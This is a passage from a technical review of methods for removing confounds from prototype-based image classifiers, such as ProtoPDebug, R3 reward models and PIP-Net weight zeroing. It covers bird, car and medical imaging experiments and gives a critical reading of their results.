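Bontempelli and colleagues first aimed to change the network as little as possible while ensuring that it hardly responds to any forbidden patch. This strict constraint makes optimisation harder, so they replaced it with a penalty. They gave the penalty a high weight (100 in the bird experiments, compared with 0.5 for the clustering loss and 0.08 for the separation loss), but it does not guarantee that a forbidden match disappears.

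In their experiments, they froze the backbone so that retraining would change the prototypes. This affects how to read the results, because whatever the backbone had encoded about squares, sea or text stayed there.

Bontempelli and colleagues also switched off projection, the step that replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image. They had noticed that projection tended to move prototypes closer to the confounds, which would have made the uncorrected ProtoPNet look worse than it was. But projection also ties each prototype to a real image, and they cite it as the reason people can understand prototypes. Developers who want corrected prototypes that are still tied to real images would have to project them after the correction, which might bring the confound back.

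### Planted squares and the comparison with outlines

In the first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues compared prototype-level feedback with pixel-level annotations on a confound they introduced themselves. They used five bird species and added coloured squares to the training photographs of three, the Black-footed Albatross, the Laysan Albatross and the Crested Auklet. The squares were all the same size, appeared at random positions and had a different colour for each species. Each of the five species had 30 training photographs, which the researchers rotated, skewed and sheared to make 900. The 132 test photographs contained no squares.

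They trained several networks, each with two prototypes per species:

- an ordinary ProtoPNet
- an ordinary ProtoPNet trained on the same photographs without squares
- ProtoPDebug with one forbidden patch for each coloured square, three in all
- ProtoPNets with IAIA-BL's loss, which penalises activation on pixels marked as irrelevant, using masks for three images, 5% of the images, 20% or all of them

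The researchers supplied the patches and masks at the start instead of collecting feedback from participants. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the losses when the feedback is correct, but not whether people can give correct feedback.

The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a class's images that the network classifies correctly with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1. They averaged F1 over the classes and repeated the training at least 15 times.

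After 15 passes through the training data, all the networks classified the training photographs almost perfectly. On the test photographs, the ordinary ProtoPNet did much worse than the one trained without squares, while ProtoPDebug matched the one trained without squares. With three masks, IAIA-BL's loss did no better than the ordinary ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with a mask for every training photograph, it did worse than ProtoPDebug with three patches.

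This is strong evidence that the forgetting loss can remove a simple confound with very little effort. It is weaker evidence about outlines in general, partly because of how Bontempelli and colleagues set λ, the weight of IAIA-BL's loss. They kept it at 0.001, the value Barnett and colleagues had used for mammograms, and report that other values gave inconsistent results. Of the four values they compared (0.001, 0.01, 1 and 100, with three runs each), 0.001 had the best average score on the test photographs. Choosing by test score favours IAIA-BL, but they tried nothing between 0.01 and 1, where a suitable value for bird photographs could lie.

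The comparison also seems to have covered only part of IAIA-BL. Bontempelli and colleagues gave all the networks the same architecture and froze the backbone. In the original method, the penalty changes the backbone as well as the prototypes. Its matching also counts the best 5% of cells, whereas ProtoPNet counts only the best one.

The confound also suits ProtoPDebug because one stored patch can represent every square of the same colour. Foliage and waves vary, so a single patch of foliage may be a poor match for the foliage on another tree.

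Even here, ProtoPDebug's prototypes sometimes matched water, which nobody had forbidden. The ProtoPNet trained without squares could also use water. Matching its score therefore shows that the squares no longer hurt performance, but not that the network was free of confounds.

### Natural backgrounds and lay judges

In the second experiment, people looked for natural confounds in the species whose classification depended most on the background. To choose these species, Bontempelli and colleagues compared a ProtoPNet trained on whole photographs with one trained on the birds alone, testing both on photographs with swapped backgrounds. They kept the 20 of the collection's 200 species with the largest difference in F1, trained a network on those, and collected feedback on the five most affected.

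The judges were native English speakers without special knowledge of birds, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. A new group of ten took part in each round. The software highlighted the 5% of pixels where a prototype's activation was highest, and dropped areas too small to judge. For each remaining patch, the judges chose whether the highlight covered some part of the bird or covered only background "or very nearly so". If at least 80% chose background, the software stored the patch as forbidden.

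The question is easy, and the judges took six seconds per image on average. Agreement between them was 96%. They had an incentive to agree, since part of their pay depended on giving the same answers as the others for five randomly chosen images. But the number of disputed patches was small in every round:

| Judges' verdict on the patch | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only background (at least 80% agreed) | 19 | 6 | 3 |
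| Part of the bird (at least 80% agreed) | 73 | 63 | 73 |
| Disputed | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| **All patches** | 97 | 74 | 78 |

The first round of feedback got rid of most of the branches and sky that the original prototypes had matched, but then one of the albatross's prototypes matched the sea, which people would have missed if they had stopped after one round. This is substitution, in which a prototype with a different confound replaces the one that people removed. The sea was already in the albatross photographs, and it became the next most useful cue once the penalty had ruled out others.

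By the third round, the researchers had accepted all ten prototypes based on the judges' answers. They required only that a prototype's single strongest match not be background, which is a looser rule than the one in the algorithm. Three of the 78 patches in that round still showed background.

The table gives F1 on the test photographs and the activation precision of each species' two prototypes, before and after the feedback.

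| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed Albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied Flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Green Violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside Sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff Swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
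| **Reported average** | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The reported average precision before feedback is inconsistent with the rest of the table. The ten values average 0.72, so the improvement is 18 percentage points instead of 22.

Bontempelli and colleagues also changed the measure of precision. IAIA-BL's version counts the pixels in the top 5% equally, while theirs gives more weight to pixels with higher activation. In the four-pixel mammogram example, the two strongest activations were 0.9 inside the relevant area and 0.6 outside it. The original measure gives 0.5, and the weighted one gives 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The bird results therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.94 IAIA-BL reached on mammograms.

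The improvement in F1 is uneven. The flycatcher and the violetear gained 0.26 each and together account for about four fifths of the total gain. The sparrow's prototype precision rose from 0.79 to 0.95, but its F1 rose by only 0.01. Either the background had contributed little to the errors for that species, or the prototypes had moved to parts of the bird that many sparrows share.

After the feedback, the two prototypes of each species had almost identical precision. They may match the same part of the bird, which would leave each species with one prototype in practice. The remembering loss can't be responsible, because the researchers switched it off for the bird experiments. The forgetting loss keeps prototypes away from the background but doesn't spread them over the head, wings and tail.

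Some of the improvement may also come from additional training. Bontempelli and colleagues compare the corrected network with the one from the first round, but not with a network that received the same amount of extra training without feedback. They also didn't test IAIA-BL in this experiment, so the only evidence comparing clicks with outlines comes from the experiment with the planted squares.

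### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

For the third experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues used part of the COVID-19 X-ray collections on which DeGrave and colleagues had found networks relying on text markers and shoulder position. They simplified the task to two classes, COVID-19 and no disease. The training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative images. The test set, from other sources, had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images.

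This time the feedback came from the researchers' own laboratory. They justified this by the high agreement in the bird experiment, but agreement about whether a highlight covers a bird is weak evidence of agreement about X-rays. No radiologist took part, and the researchers forbade only obvious confounds, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. They note that a specialist could give more detailed feedback about the lungs.

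The network had two prototypes per class, only one of which was active. F1 rose from 0.26 for the ordinary ProtoPNet to 0.55 in the third round, and was 0.54 in the fourth. By then the researchers no longer saw confounds in the prototypes.

Confounds were everywhere in these images, so the researchers also marked good patches that the prototypes did not yet match, and the remembering loss moved the prototypes towards them during retraining. When they repeated the last two rounds without this loss, F1 fell to 0.44 in the third round and 0.40 in the fourth. They also cut the weights of the clustering and separation losses to a quarter late in the process to give the feedback more influence.

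The feedback doubled F1, but from an extremely low starting point. If the reported F1 is the average of the two classes' scores, as in the experiment with squares, a network that called every test image positive would score 0.26. That fits the researchers' remark that the uncorrected network predicted COVID-19 too often. Tossing a coin for each image would score about 0.49 on the same measure. The feedback therefore took the network from useless at the new hospitals to slightly better than chance.

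Several things may have kept it from doing better. Moving a prototype from an elbow to a lung does not ensure that it matches a sign of disease there, and it could still pick up differences in sharpness or contrast between the collections. The 250 positive training images may also have been too few. Bontempelli and colleagues describe this evaluation as preliminary, and it is stronger evidence that the loop can run on medical images than that the result is fit for use.

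### Larger networks and later tests

All three experiments are small. In the largest, people gave feedback on ten prototypes, two for each of five bird species. This took each judge about 25 minutes over all three rounds, or roughly four hours for ten judges. Bontempelli and colleagues say that more prototypes per class brought no benefit, but the original ProtoPNet had ten for each of 200 species. At five images per prototype and six seconds per image, one person would need almost 17 hours to look through those 2,000 prototypes once.

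Bontempelli and colleagues expected their method to work on other kinds of prototype network but left testing this to future work. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) came closest to testing it in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, where they added the forgetting loss to PIP-Net, a newer prototype network. PIP-Net learned between 100 and 200 prototypes in their experiments.

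The experiments used two image collections with known confounds. In Waterbirds, most of the training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the confound is whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. Six computer science students looked at the ten best-matching patches for each prototype and marked the prototypes that did not focus on the animal. Pairs of students judged the same network and agreed on 97.9% of the prototypes for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift.

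Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the network performs worst. For example, a network that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land, even if its average accuracy is high.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 71.9 | 52.4 |
| Forgetting loss from ProtoPDebug | 71.6 | 52.4 |
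| Deletion of the marked prototypes | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| Deletion followed by ordinary retraining | 72.5 | 53.3 |
| CBDebug | 79.4 | 57.3 |

The forgetting loss made no difference, and simply deleting the marked prototypes did slightly better. Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between sessions, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, there is no sign of the large improvement that Bontempelli and colleagues found with planted squares.

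CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's own method, made better use of the students' judgements, so the judgements were evidently useful. CBDebug measures how strongly the marked prototypes match each training image and gives more weight to images where the match does not go with the usual label, such as waterbirds on land. It also pastes marked patches into images that follow the usual pattern. Both steps weaken the link between background and label in the training data. The forgetting loss leaves that link intact, so the background remains a useful cue for any prototype that can match it without resembling a stored patch too closely.

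This test was an inexact replication by researchers with a competing method. They gave feedback once, whereas ProtoPDebug relies on repeated rounds to catch substitutes such as the sea. They also retrained the whole network, including the backbone that Bontempelli and colleagues had frozen. PIP-Net has many more prototypes, so a background could survive in several that each student judged acceptable. The method may also be less dependable with more classes, even on planted squares. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, ran it on 200 bird species, 100 of them with squares, and found that its effect on accuracy varied widely from one person's feedback to the next.

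## Rating prototypes and training a model of the ratings

If people can only forbid or keep a prototype, their feedback doesn't distinguish one that shows only sky from one that shows a wing with too much sky around it. They also have to look at every prototype they judge, which is a problem in a network with 2,000 prototypes. Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, instead ask people to rate a sample of prototypes from 1 to 5, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. The reward model can then rate every prototype, including new ones that appear during the correction, without anyone looking at them.

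The idea comes from language models, which developers often adjust using a reward model trained on people's preferences. Li and colleagues call their method R3, after its three steps, reweighing, reselection and retraining. They say that the feedback could also be yes-or-no verdicts or direct comparisons, but that ratings worked best for them.

### From 500 ratings to a reward

Each rater sees a photograph with one prototype's activation map laid over it. The base score depends on how much of the highlighted area lies on the bird:

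| Score | Share of the highlighted area on the bird |
|---|---|
| 5 | More than 80% |
| 4 | 50–80% |
| 3 | 20–50% |
| 2 | Up to 20% |
| 1 | None |

The rater can then add or subtract a point for how meaningful or characteristic the highlighted part is. A map that lies 60% on the bird could get a 5 if it highlights a distinctive red crown.

Li and colleagues recruited six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate each map, and averaged their scores. They collected 700 averages from 4,200 individual judgements. They used 500 averages for training and the other 200 for testing. Checking 2,000 prototypes once with ProtoPDebug would take 10,000 judgements.

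Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) argue in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that fine-grained ratings can be unreliable when people don't agree on what each option means, so they ask people to pick the better of two prototypes instead. Li and colleagues address this problem by tying their scores to a rule about overlap. The optional extra point weakens this solution because they have no rule for what makes a part characteristic.

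Li and colleagues use comparisons too, but they derive them from the ratings. The 500 ratings form 124,750 possible pairs. They left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point and trained the reward model on the remaining 49,000 or so, each labelled only with which of the two had the higher rating. This takes much less work than asking people for 49,000 comparisons, but the pairs add no information to the 500 ratings. They also lose some, since a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 3 against a 2. Still, they preserve more than yes-or-no verdicts would, because those can't rank two rejected prototypes.

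The reward model processes the photograph and the activation map in two separate networks and combines the results into a reward *r* between 0 and 1. To learn from the pairs, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts two scores into the probability that people prefer one item to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With rewards of 0.90 for A and 0.13 for B, the formula gives a 68% probability that raters prefer A. If they did prefer A, training pushes the two rewards further apart. If they preferred B, training brings the rewards closer together and eventually reverses their order.

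The reward model gave the higher reward to the higher-rated map in 90.1% of pairs made from the held-out ratings, compared with 50% for random guessing. The 200 held-out ratings could form 19,900 pairs, but the test used only 13,831, so it probably also left out pairs with close ratings.

### Moving or replacing a prototype

Reweighing is meant for prototypes that are partly right. For each prototype *p* with a low average reward, the optimiser maximises this sum:

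Σ over training images of its class [ rᵢ / (λ‖zᵢ − p‖² + 1) ]

Here *zᵢ* is the patch of image *i* that lies closest to the prototype, *rᵢ* is the reward for the prototype's activation map on that image, and λ is 100. Each fraction grows as the prototype approaches the patch, and a higher reward gives that growth more weight. The optimiser can change only the prototype, so it moves the prototype towards patches with high rewards.

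Suppose the patch closest to the prototype is a wing in one photograph and foliage in another, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.1. Both patches are at a squared distance of 0.01, so both denominators are 2 and the fractions are 0.40 and 0.05. The pull towards the wing is eight times as strong, so the prototype moves towards the wing.

Now suppose the closest patch is foliage in both photographs, with a reward of 0.1 each time. The photographs also contain wings, but these aren't the closest patches, so they don't appear in the sum and don't affect the prototype. The prototype can only move from one piece of foliage towards another, and the low rewards weaken that movement. Li and colleagues found that reweighing barely moved prototypes rated 1 and was more likely to help those rated 2 or higher.

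Reselection replaces the prototypes that reweighing can't fix. If a prototype's average reward over its class's training images is below a threshold, or if it duplicates another prototype of the class, the software tries a random patch from a random image of the same class. It keeps the new patch if its average reward exceeds a second, higher threshold and no other prototype uses it. Otherwise it draws again. Li and colleagues drew patches at random rather than searching for the one with the highest reward because random draws gave more varied prototypes and took less computation.

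The researchers tuned the thresholds for each network. The software replaced a prototype if its average reward fell below a threshold, which ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across networks. A new patch needed a minimum reward of 0.40 to 0.50, again depending on the network. In the networks with ten prototypes per class, the software replaced between 14% and 19% of the prototypes and reweighed between 30% and 37%.

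A new patch has to score well with the reward model, but it doesn't have to help tell one species from another. The backbone and the last-layer weights are also still fitted to the old prototypes. Accuracy therefore falls sharply after these two steps, and the last step retrains the network with ProtoPNet's original loss so that the backbone, prototypes and last-layer weights suit one another again.

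### Results on birds and cars

Li and colleagues tested R3 on the 200 bird species that Chen and colleagues had used for ProtoPNet. Each table cell gives the value for the original network, then after reselection and reweighing, then after retraining. Activation precision is the weighted version from ProtoPDebug. The first network has five prototypes per class, and the others have ten. The ensemble combines the predictions of all six networks.

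| Backbone | Accuracy (%) | Average reward | Activation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (five per class) | 76.3 → 62.8 → 77.8 | 0.61 → 0.70 → 0.71 | 70.3 → 85.6 → 86.6 |
| VGG-19 | 77.6 → 50.4 → 79.6 | 0.46 → 0.64 → 0.67 | 63.1 → 82.7 → 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.7 → 58.1 → 80.2 | 0.40 → 0.51 → 0.54 | 85.6 → 90.3 → 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.5 → 56.4 → 80.3 | 0.36 → 0.50 → 0.54 | 71.5 → 83.7 → 83.5 |
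| DenseNet-121 | 79.6 → 54.7 → 80.4 | 0.48 → 0.58 → 0.58 | 66.2 → 86.7 → 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.8 → 62.8 → 79.5 | 0.48 → 0.57 → 0.56 | 82.6 → 87.6 → 87.6 |
| Ensemble | 82.9 → 70.5 → 84.4 | | |

The most convincing result is the rise in average activation precision from 73% to 87%, because this metric uses the bird outlines supplied with the photographs and doesn't depend on the reward model. The reward also rose, but that was expected because R3 selects prototypes for their reward.

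The gains in accuracy are small. Five of the six networks gained between 0.8 and 2 percentage points, and DenseNet-161 lost 0.3. In the first draft of the work, *Improving Prototypical Part Networks with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Netzorg, Li and Yu (2023) reported that single networks became less accurate and only ensembles improved.

As with ProtoPDebug, some of the gain may come from the additional training alone. Li and colleagues did vary the number of ratings, which helps a little:

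| Ratings used | Accuracy of the reward model (%) | Accuracy of the corrected ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.5 | 77.7 |
| 200 | 77.3 | 80.2 |
| 300 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| 400 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| 500 | 90.1 | 84.4 |

The uncorrected ensemble reached 82.9%, so feedback from fewer than 300 ratings made the results worse, even after retraining. Part of the gain at 500 ratings might still come from the additional training, but the quality of the reward model clearly matters.

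Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on photographs of 196 car models, with new ratings and a new reward model. Accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2 points in all six networks, and the average reward rose from 0.72 to 0.86. They couldn't calculate activation precision because this collection has no outlines of the cars. R3 also added about a point to the accuracy of two newer prototype networks on the bird photographs.

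### Retraining without a penalty

The original loss contains neither the reward nor a penalty like ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss, so training with it can move a corrected prototype from the wing to foliage if foliage predicts the species better. Donnelly and colleagues make a related point when they contrast R3 with their own method, which is guaranteed to meet a user's constraints if any well-performing model can.

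Li and colleagues found little sign of relapse during retraining. The average reward rose from 0.58 to 0.60 and activation precision from 86.1% to 86.8%. Precision fell in two of the six networks, by 1.1 points at most, and the reward fell by 0.01 in one. In a 2023 draft, Netzorg and colleagues reported slightly more decline, with the reward falling by 0.02 or 0.03 in three of the six networks.

However, these are averages over all prototypes. If 50 of VGG-19's 384 replaced prototypes had returned to the background while the other prototypes improved slightly, the average could still have risen. A better test would follow the replaced prototypes and count how many fell below the threshold again.

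The confounds in these experiments were also fairly weak. Li and colleagues suggest that shortcuts have only limited predictive power, so removing them improves both accuracy and interpretability. This is plausible for branches and sky, which appear behind many of the 200 species. Once a prototype has moved to a bird's head, moving back to the background would do little to reduce the loss. But the original loss does reward a prototype for matching a coloured square or an X-ray marker that appears in only one class.

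The accuracy figures can't settle this either, because Li and colleagues used the standard test photographs instead of a clean test set.

### What the reward leaves out

The reward predicts whether people will find a prototype meaningful. For bird images, this mostly depends on whether the prototype covers the bird. A prototype can therefore get a high reward while responding to something irrelevant about that part of the photograph, such as its sharpness or lighting. Netzorg and colleagues acknowledge that the reward might also penalise prototypes that use texture or contrast in a way that helps the network classify images but looks confusing to a person.

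Raters also see more of the activation map than the network uses. Before correction, the ResNet-34 network had the highest activation precision of the six networks but the second-lowest reward. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the fact that activation precision considers only the strongest 5% of the map, while people respond to the much larger region in warm colours. ProtoPNet uses only each prototype's best match in its prediction, so raters may mark a prototype down for faint background activation that has no effect on the result.

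The reward model could have a confound of its own, because it is an image network trained on only 500 ratings. Birds are usually near the middle of these photographs, so a model that rewarded activation just for being near the middle would often match the raters' scores, and the prototypes it rewarded highly would usually have high activation precision.

Since each rating concerns one photograph, the reward model also can't learn whether a prototype matches the same thing in different photographs. A prototype may match a head in one and a wing in another and get a high reward both times. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, and also that several high-reward prototypes of a class can still end up on the same part of the bird.

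*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel et al., 2025) describes software that lets people split such mixed prototypes. It shows the patches that match a prototype, and a person sorts some of them into two groups. It then copies the prototype and trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, while the rest of the network stays fixed. The procedure is meant to make prototypes easier to understand, but it might also help with a prototype that matches both wings and foliage, because people could then reject the foliage prototype and keep the wing one.

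### Ratings from radiologists

Li and colleagues tested R3 on birds and cars but not on medical images. Radiologists have rated prototypes in other work, though to evaluate a network. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist scored a ProtoPNet's mammography prototypes from 1 to 5 for how specific they were to their class. She found about 88% of the malignant prototypes acceptable but only half of the benign ones. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning*, two radiologists scored five prototypes per class for a network that reads breast tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, and the benign prototypes did better than the malignant ones.

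Scores like these could train a reward model, but collecting enough of them would be harder than it was for birds. Anyone can see whether a highlight covers a bird, so Li and colleagues could hire six untrained raters per image and average their scores. Judging whether a patch of breast tissue is typical of cancer takes a specialist. R3 began to help on birds at 300 ratings, and collecting even that many with six specialists per image would take 1,800 expert judgements.

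## Switching confounded prototypes off in a trained model

Outlines, forbidden patches and ratings all take effect through further training. Nauta and colleagues propose a simpler method, in which a person looks through a trained network's prototypes and sets the last-layer weights of the confounded ones to zero, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They propose it partly because they consider clinicians' time too scarce for annotation, which they describe as complex, expensive and often unfeasible.

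Bontempelli and colleagues had already pointed out that correcting the weights is enough when the network also has good prototypes. The quality of the prototypes depends on how the network learned them, so Nauta and colleagues used PIP-Net, which is designed to learn a small number of prototypes that each show one recognisable thing.

### How PIP-Net reaches a decision

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) uses the backbone's output features as prototypes instead of ProtoPNet's stored lists of numbers. In the medical experiments, the backbone turns an image into a 13 by 13 grid with 768 numbers in each cell, one for every possible prototype. The network scales each cell's numbers to add up to 1, so each number is the probability that the cell shows that prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest value anywhere in the grid.

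class score = Σ over prototypes [ presence score × last-layer weight ]

The last layer's weights can't be negative, so a prototype can add evidence for a class but not against one. A person can read the layer as a scoring sheet, and setting a weight to zero removes that prototype's contribution to the class's score. If an image contains none of the prototypes with nonzero weights, every class scores zero and the network abstains.

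PIP-Net first learns its prototypes without labels. ProtoPNet's training assumes that images of the same class share the same parts, and Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues use cartoons to show how this assumption can fail. In one class of cartoons, the children are happy because there is either a sun or a dog, and a network trained on the labels may learn a single prototype for both. Mixed prototypes are also a problem for correction, because switching off a prototype that matches both foliage and wings removes the wings too.

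To avoid this, the software makes two altered versions of each training image that a person would still find similar. Training then minimises an alignment loss:

alignment loss = −average over cells [ log(z′ · z″) ]

Here z′ and z″ are the probabilities for the same patch in the two versions, and the dot means multiplying them prototype by prototype and adding the results. With only two prototypes, the loss is 0.20 if both versions give probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), and 1.71 if one gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9). If both give (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.69, so training favours assigning each patch clearly to one prototype. A network could also achieve this by assigning every patch to the same prototype, so a second loss encourages each prototype to appear somewhere in every small batch of images.

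Only then does the network use the labels, to learn the last-layer weights and fine-tune the prototypes. This stage pushes most weights to zero, and a prototype with no remaining weight has no effect on the answer. Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on four collections:

| Collection | Task | Training images | Test accuracy | Prototypes in use | Average per test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
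| ISIC | Benign or malignant skin lesion | 19,190 | 94.1% | 119 | 13.8 |
| MURA | Normal or abnormal bone X-ray | 36,808 | 82.1% | 75 | 7.6 |
| Hip | Fracture or no fracture | 7,548 | 94.0% | 99 | 7.4 |
| Ankle | Fracture or no fracture | 20,835 | 77.3% | 29 | 2.5 |

ISIC and MURA are public datasets, and the hip and ankle X-rays come from Ziekenhuisgroep Twente, a Dutch hospital group. One person would need almost 17 hours to look through ProtoPNet's 2,000 bird prototypes, at about 30 seconds each. At the same rate, the skin prototypes would take an hour and the ankle prototypes 15 minutes, although medical images probably take longer to judge.

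The longer the second training stage lasts, the fewer prototypes remain in use, but then one prototype may have to cover several things. In MURA, for example, one prototype matches various kinds of metal hardware in different parts of the body. This is harmless for telling normal from abnormal, but a prototype that combined a fracture with a text label would be hard to correct.

### What inspection revealed

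Nauta and colleagues found a prototype for rotated text among the MURA prototypes that counted as evidence for "normal". Prototypes for metal plates, screws and artificial joints correctly counted towards "abnormal", since MURA defines hardware as an abnormality. One of these also exposed an image with visible metal that had been mislabelled "normal".

A few of the hip X-rays contained a different kind of text, in the upper-right corner. PIP-Net had learned a prototype for this text in the first stage but didn't use it for classification. Learning without labels can reveal such artefacts even when they don't predict anything, which helps people check a collection for leftover patient details, for example.

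In the ankle images, a prototype for casts and splints counted as evidence of a fracture. Patients wear these after treatment, so they appear in follow-up images, which the researchers had meant to exclude. They suggested finding the images that match the prototype and removing them from the collection. This corrects the data instead of the network, but someone would have to check the matches, since the prototype also matched soft tissue in a few images.

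Nauta and colleagues compared the ankle and hip prototypes with medical standards, with help from a trauma surgeon. The most frequent ankle prototype matched a common type of fracture of the fibula, the thinner bone of the lower leg. One of the two most important hip prototypes was harder to judge because it matched the joint itself, often slightly above the fracture. White lines there may be signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age, as hip fractures do. A doctor might consider that prototype useful evidence about the patient or a shortcut that avoids looking for the fracture, and the researchers leave the question open.

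### Switching off the coloured patches

Coloured calibration patches in ISIC were an easier confound to define. They appear in half of the dataset's benign images and none of its malignant ones.

Nauta and colleagues identified the confounded prototypes using existing masks of the coloured patches in each image, rather than asking clinicians to pick them out. They classed a prototype as patch-related if at least 20% of the places where it appeared overlapped with a mask, which gave 43 prototypes. They say a person could have done the same by eye, since only 119 prototypes were in use, but they didn't test this.

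They then set the weights of all 43 to zero and compared the network before and after. They also tested it on malignant images with coloured patches pasted in, a combination that never occurs in the original collection.

| Images classified correctly (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign, with coloured patches | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign, without patches | 95.6 | 93.8 |
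| Malignant, original images | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant, with patches pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |

Before the correction, pasting a patch into images of malignant lesions that the network had classified correctly made it call most of them benign. Afterwards, a pasted patch lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. Because the researchers inserted the patches themselves and measured the effect, this drop in sensitivity is strong evidence that zeroing the weights removed most of the network's reliance on the patches. Judged by standard test accuracy alone, the correction would have seemed to make the network slightly worse.

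In one of their examples, a malignant lesion with a pasted patch scored 271.7 for benign and 48.1 for malignant. After the correction, the benign score fell to 0.2 and the malignant score stayed at 48.1, because switching off a prototype subtracts only its own contribution.

The example also shows that the reviewer has to be thorough. The 43 prototypes had contributed about 271 points in total. If a reviewer had missed prototypes responsible for a fifth of that, the remaining 54 points would still have outweighed the evidence for cancer. A confound spread over dozens of prototypes can persist if the reviewer misses a few of them, a risk the experiment avoided by using masks.

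The correction slightly worsened performance on images without patches. Across the whole test set, the network recognised about 8 more of the 361 malignant lesions but misclassified about 27 more of the 2,736 benign ones as malignant. The extra errors probably arose because a prototype could count as patch-related even if up to 80% of its matches were elsewhere. Some of the 43 prototypes may also have matched ordinary skin, so switching them off would have removed legitimate evidence for "benign".

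Oddly, the corrected network still did much better on benign images with patches (99.9%) than on those without (93.8%). If the patches no longer mattered, the two groups should be about equally difficult, unless the lesions themselves differ. Nauta and colleagues take the high figure as a sign that the network had learned other relevant prototypes. It still found an average of 2.6 prototypes in each image with patches, down from 13.6. But these remaining prototypes may respond to something else those images share, such as lighting or the type of camera. Pasting patches into malignant images can't detect such a second confound, because it copies only the patch.

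### X-rays from the emergency room

The researchers found a confound in the hip X-rays by looking through the prototypes. Of the 42 that counted as evidence of a fracture, 20 appeared in only one type of view, which the hospital takes in the emergency room when a patient can't move. The edge of the bed is visible in some of these images. Patients who can't move are much more likely to have a broken hip, so the view alone predicts the diagnosis.

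When Nauta and colleagues switched these prototypes off, roughly half of the images with that view scored zero for both classes, and the network abstained on them. In one example, the fracture score dropped from 121 to 0. They conclude that the network had based some of its answers only on the type of view.

That may be right, but a prototype for a real fracture could also appear in only one view, because a fracture looks different from another angle. One of the ankle prototypes that Nauta and colleagues consider medically sensible appears only in images taken from the front, and another covers the same area from the side. The hip correction may therefore have removed some prototypes that showed real fractures. The evidence is much weaker than for the skin lesions, because Nauta and colleagues don't report accuracy after the correction or paste emergency-room features into other images.

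The correction showed that evidence was missing but could not supply it. Although abstaining is safer than answering for the wrong reason, a network that abstains on half of these images is of little help to the patients most likely to need treatment.

Some confounds are also hard to recognise without medical training. University of Twente's *Developing AI that doctors can trust* describes another hip-fracture detector from the same research group. It was 93% accurate on data from the hospital, but when the researchers edited the fractures out of X-rays, it still classified 25% of them as showing a fracture. A radiologist on the team worked out that it was using wrinkled skin, a sign of age.

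### What an untouched backbone means

Switching off a prototype takes no training time, and a developer can undo it by restoring the old weight. The effect on any image is easy to calculate in advance. Retraining has none of these advantages, because it can change how the network handles images unrelated to the confound.

The backbone still detects the coloured patches after the correction. In PIP-Net, this can even help, because the prototype probabilities in each cell add up to 1. If a disabled prototype has a probability of 0.9 in a cell that shows a coloured patch, all the other prototypes share the remaining 0.1, so the active ones can respond only weakly to the patch. Retraining the backbone until it no longer recognised patches might instead give other prototypes high probabilities in those cells.

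This protection is incomplete. A cell's features also depend on the surrounding pixels, so a prototype that seems to match the skin next to a patch may be responding partly to the patch. The backbone also learned its features from images in which the patches made half of the benign cases easy, so it may have learned less about lesions, and zeroing weights can't make up for that. Donnelly and colleagues found that simply removing the prototypes users rejected lowered accuracy on 200 bird species by 6.4 percentage points on average.

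Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the last layer after switching the prototypes off, since earlier work on ordinary networks found that a small set of images without the confound was enough for this. Training on the original ISIC images would again reward any active prototype that responds even weakly to a coloured patch, and could restore the disabled ones unless the developer kept their weights at zero. So the method is fast as long as developers don't need to train the network again, for instance to add images from a new hospital.

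### Deleting prototypes in networks for text

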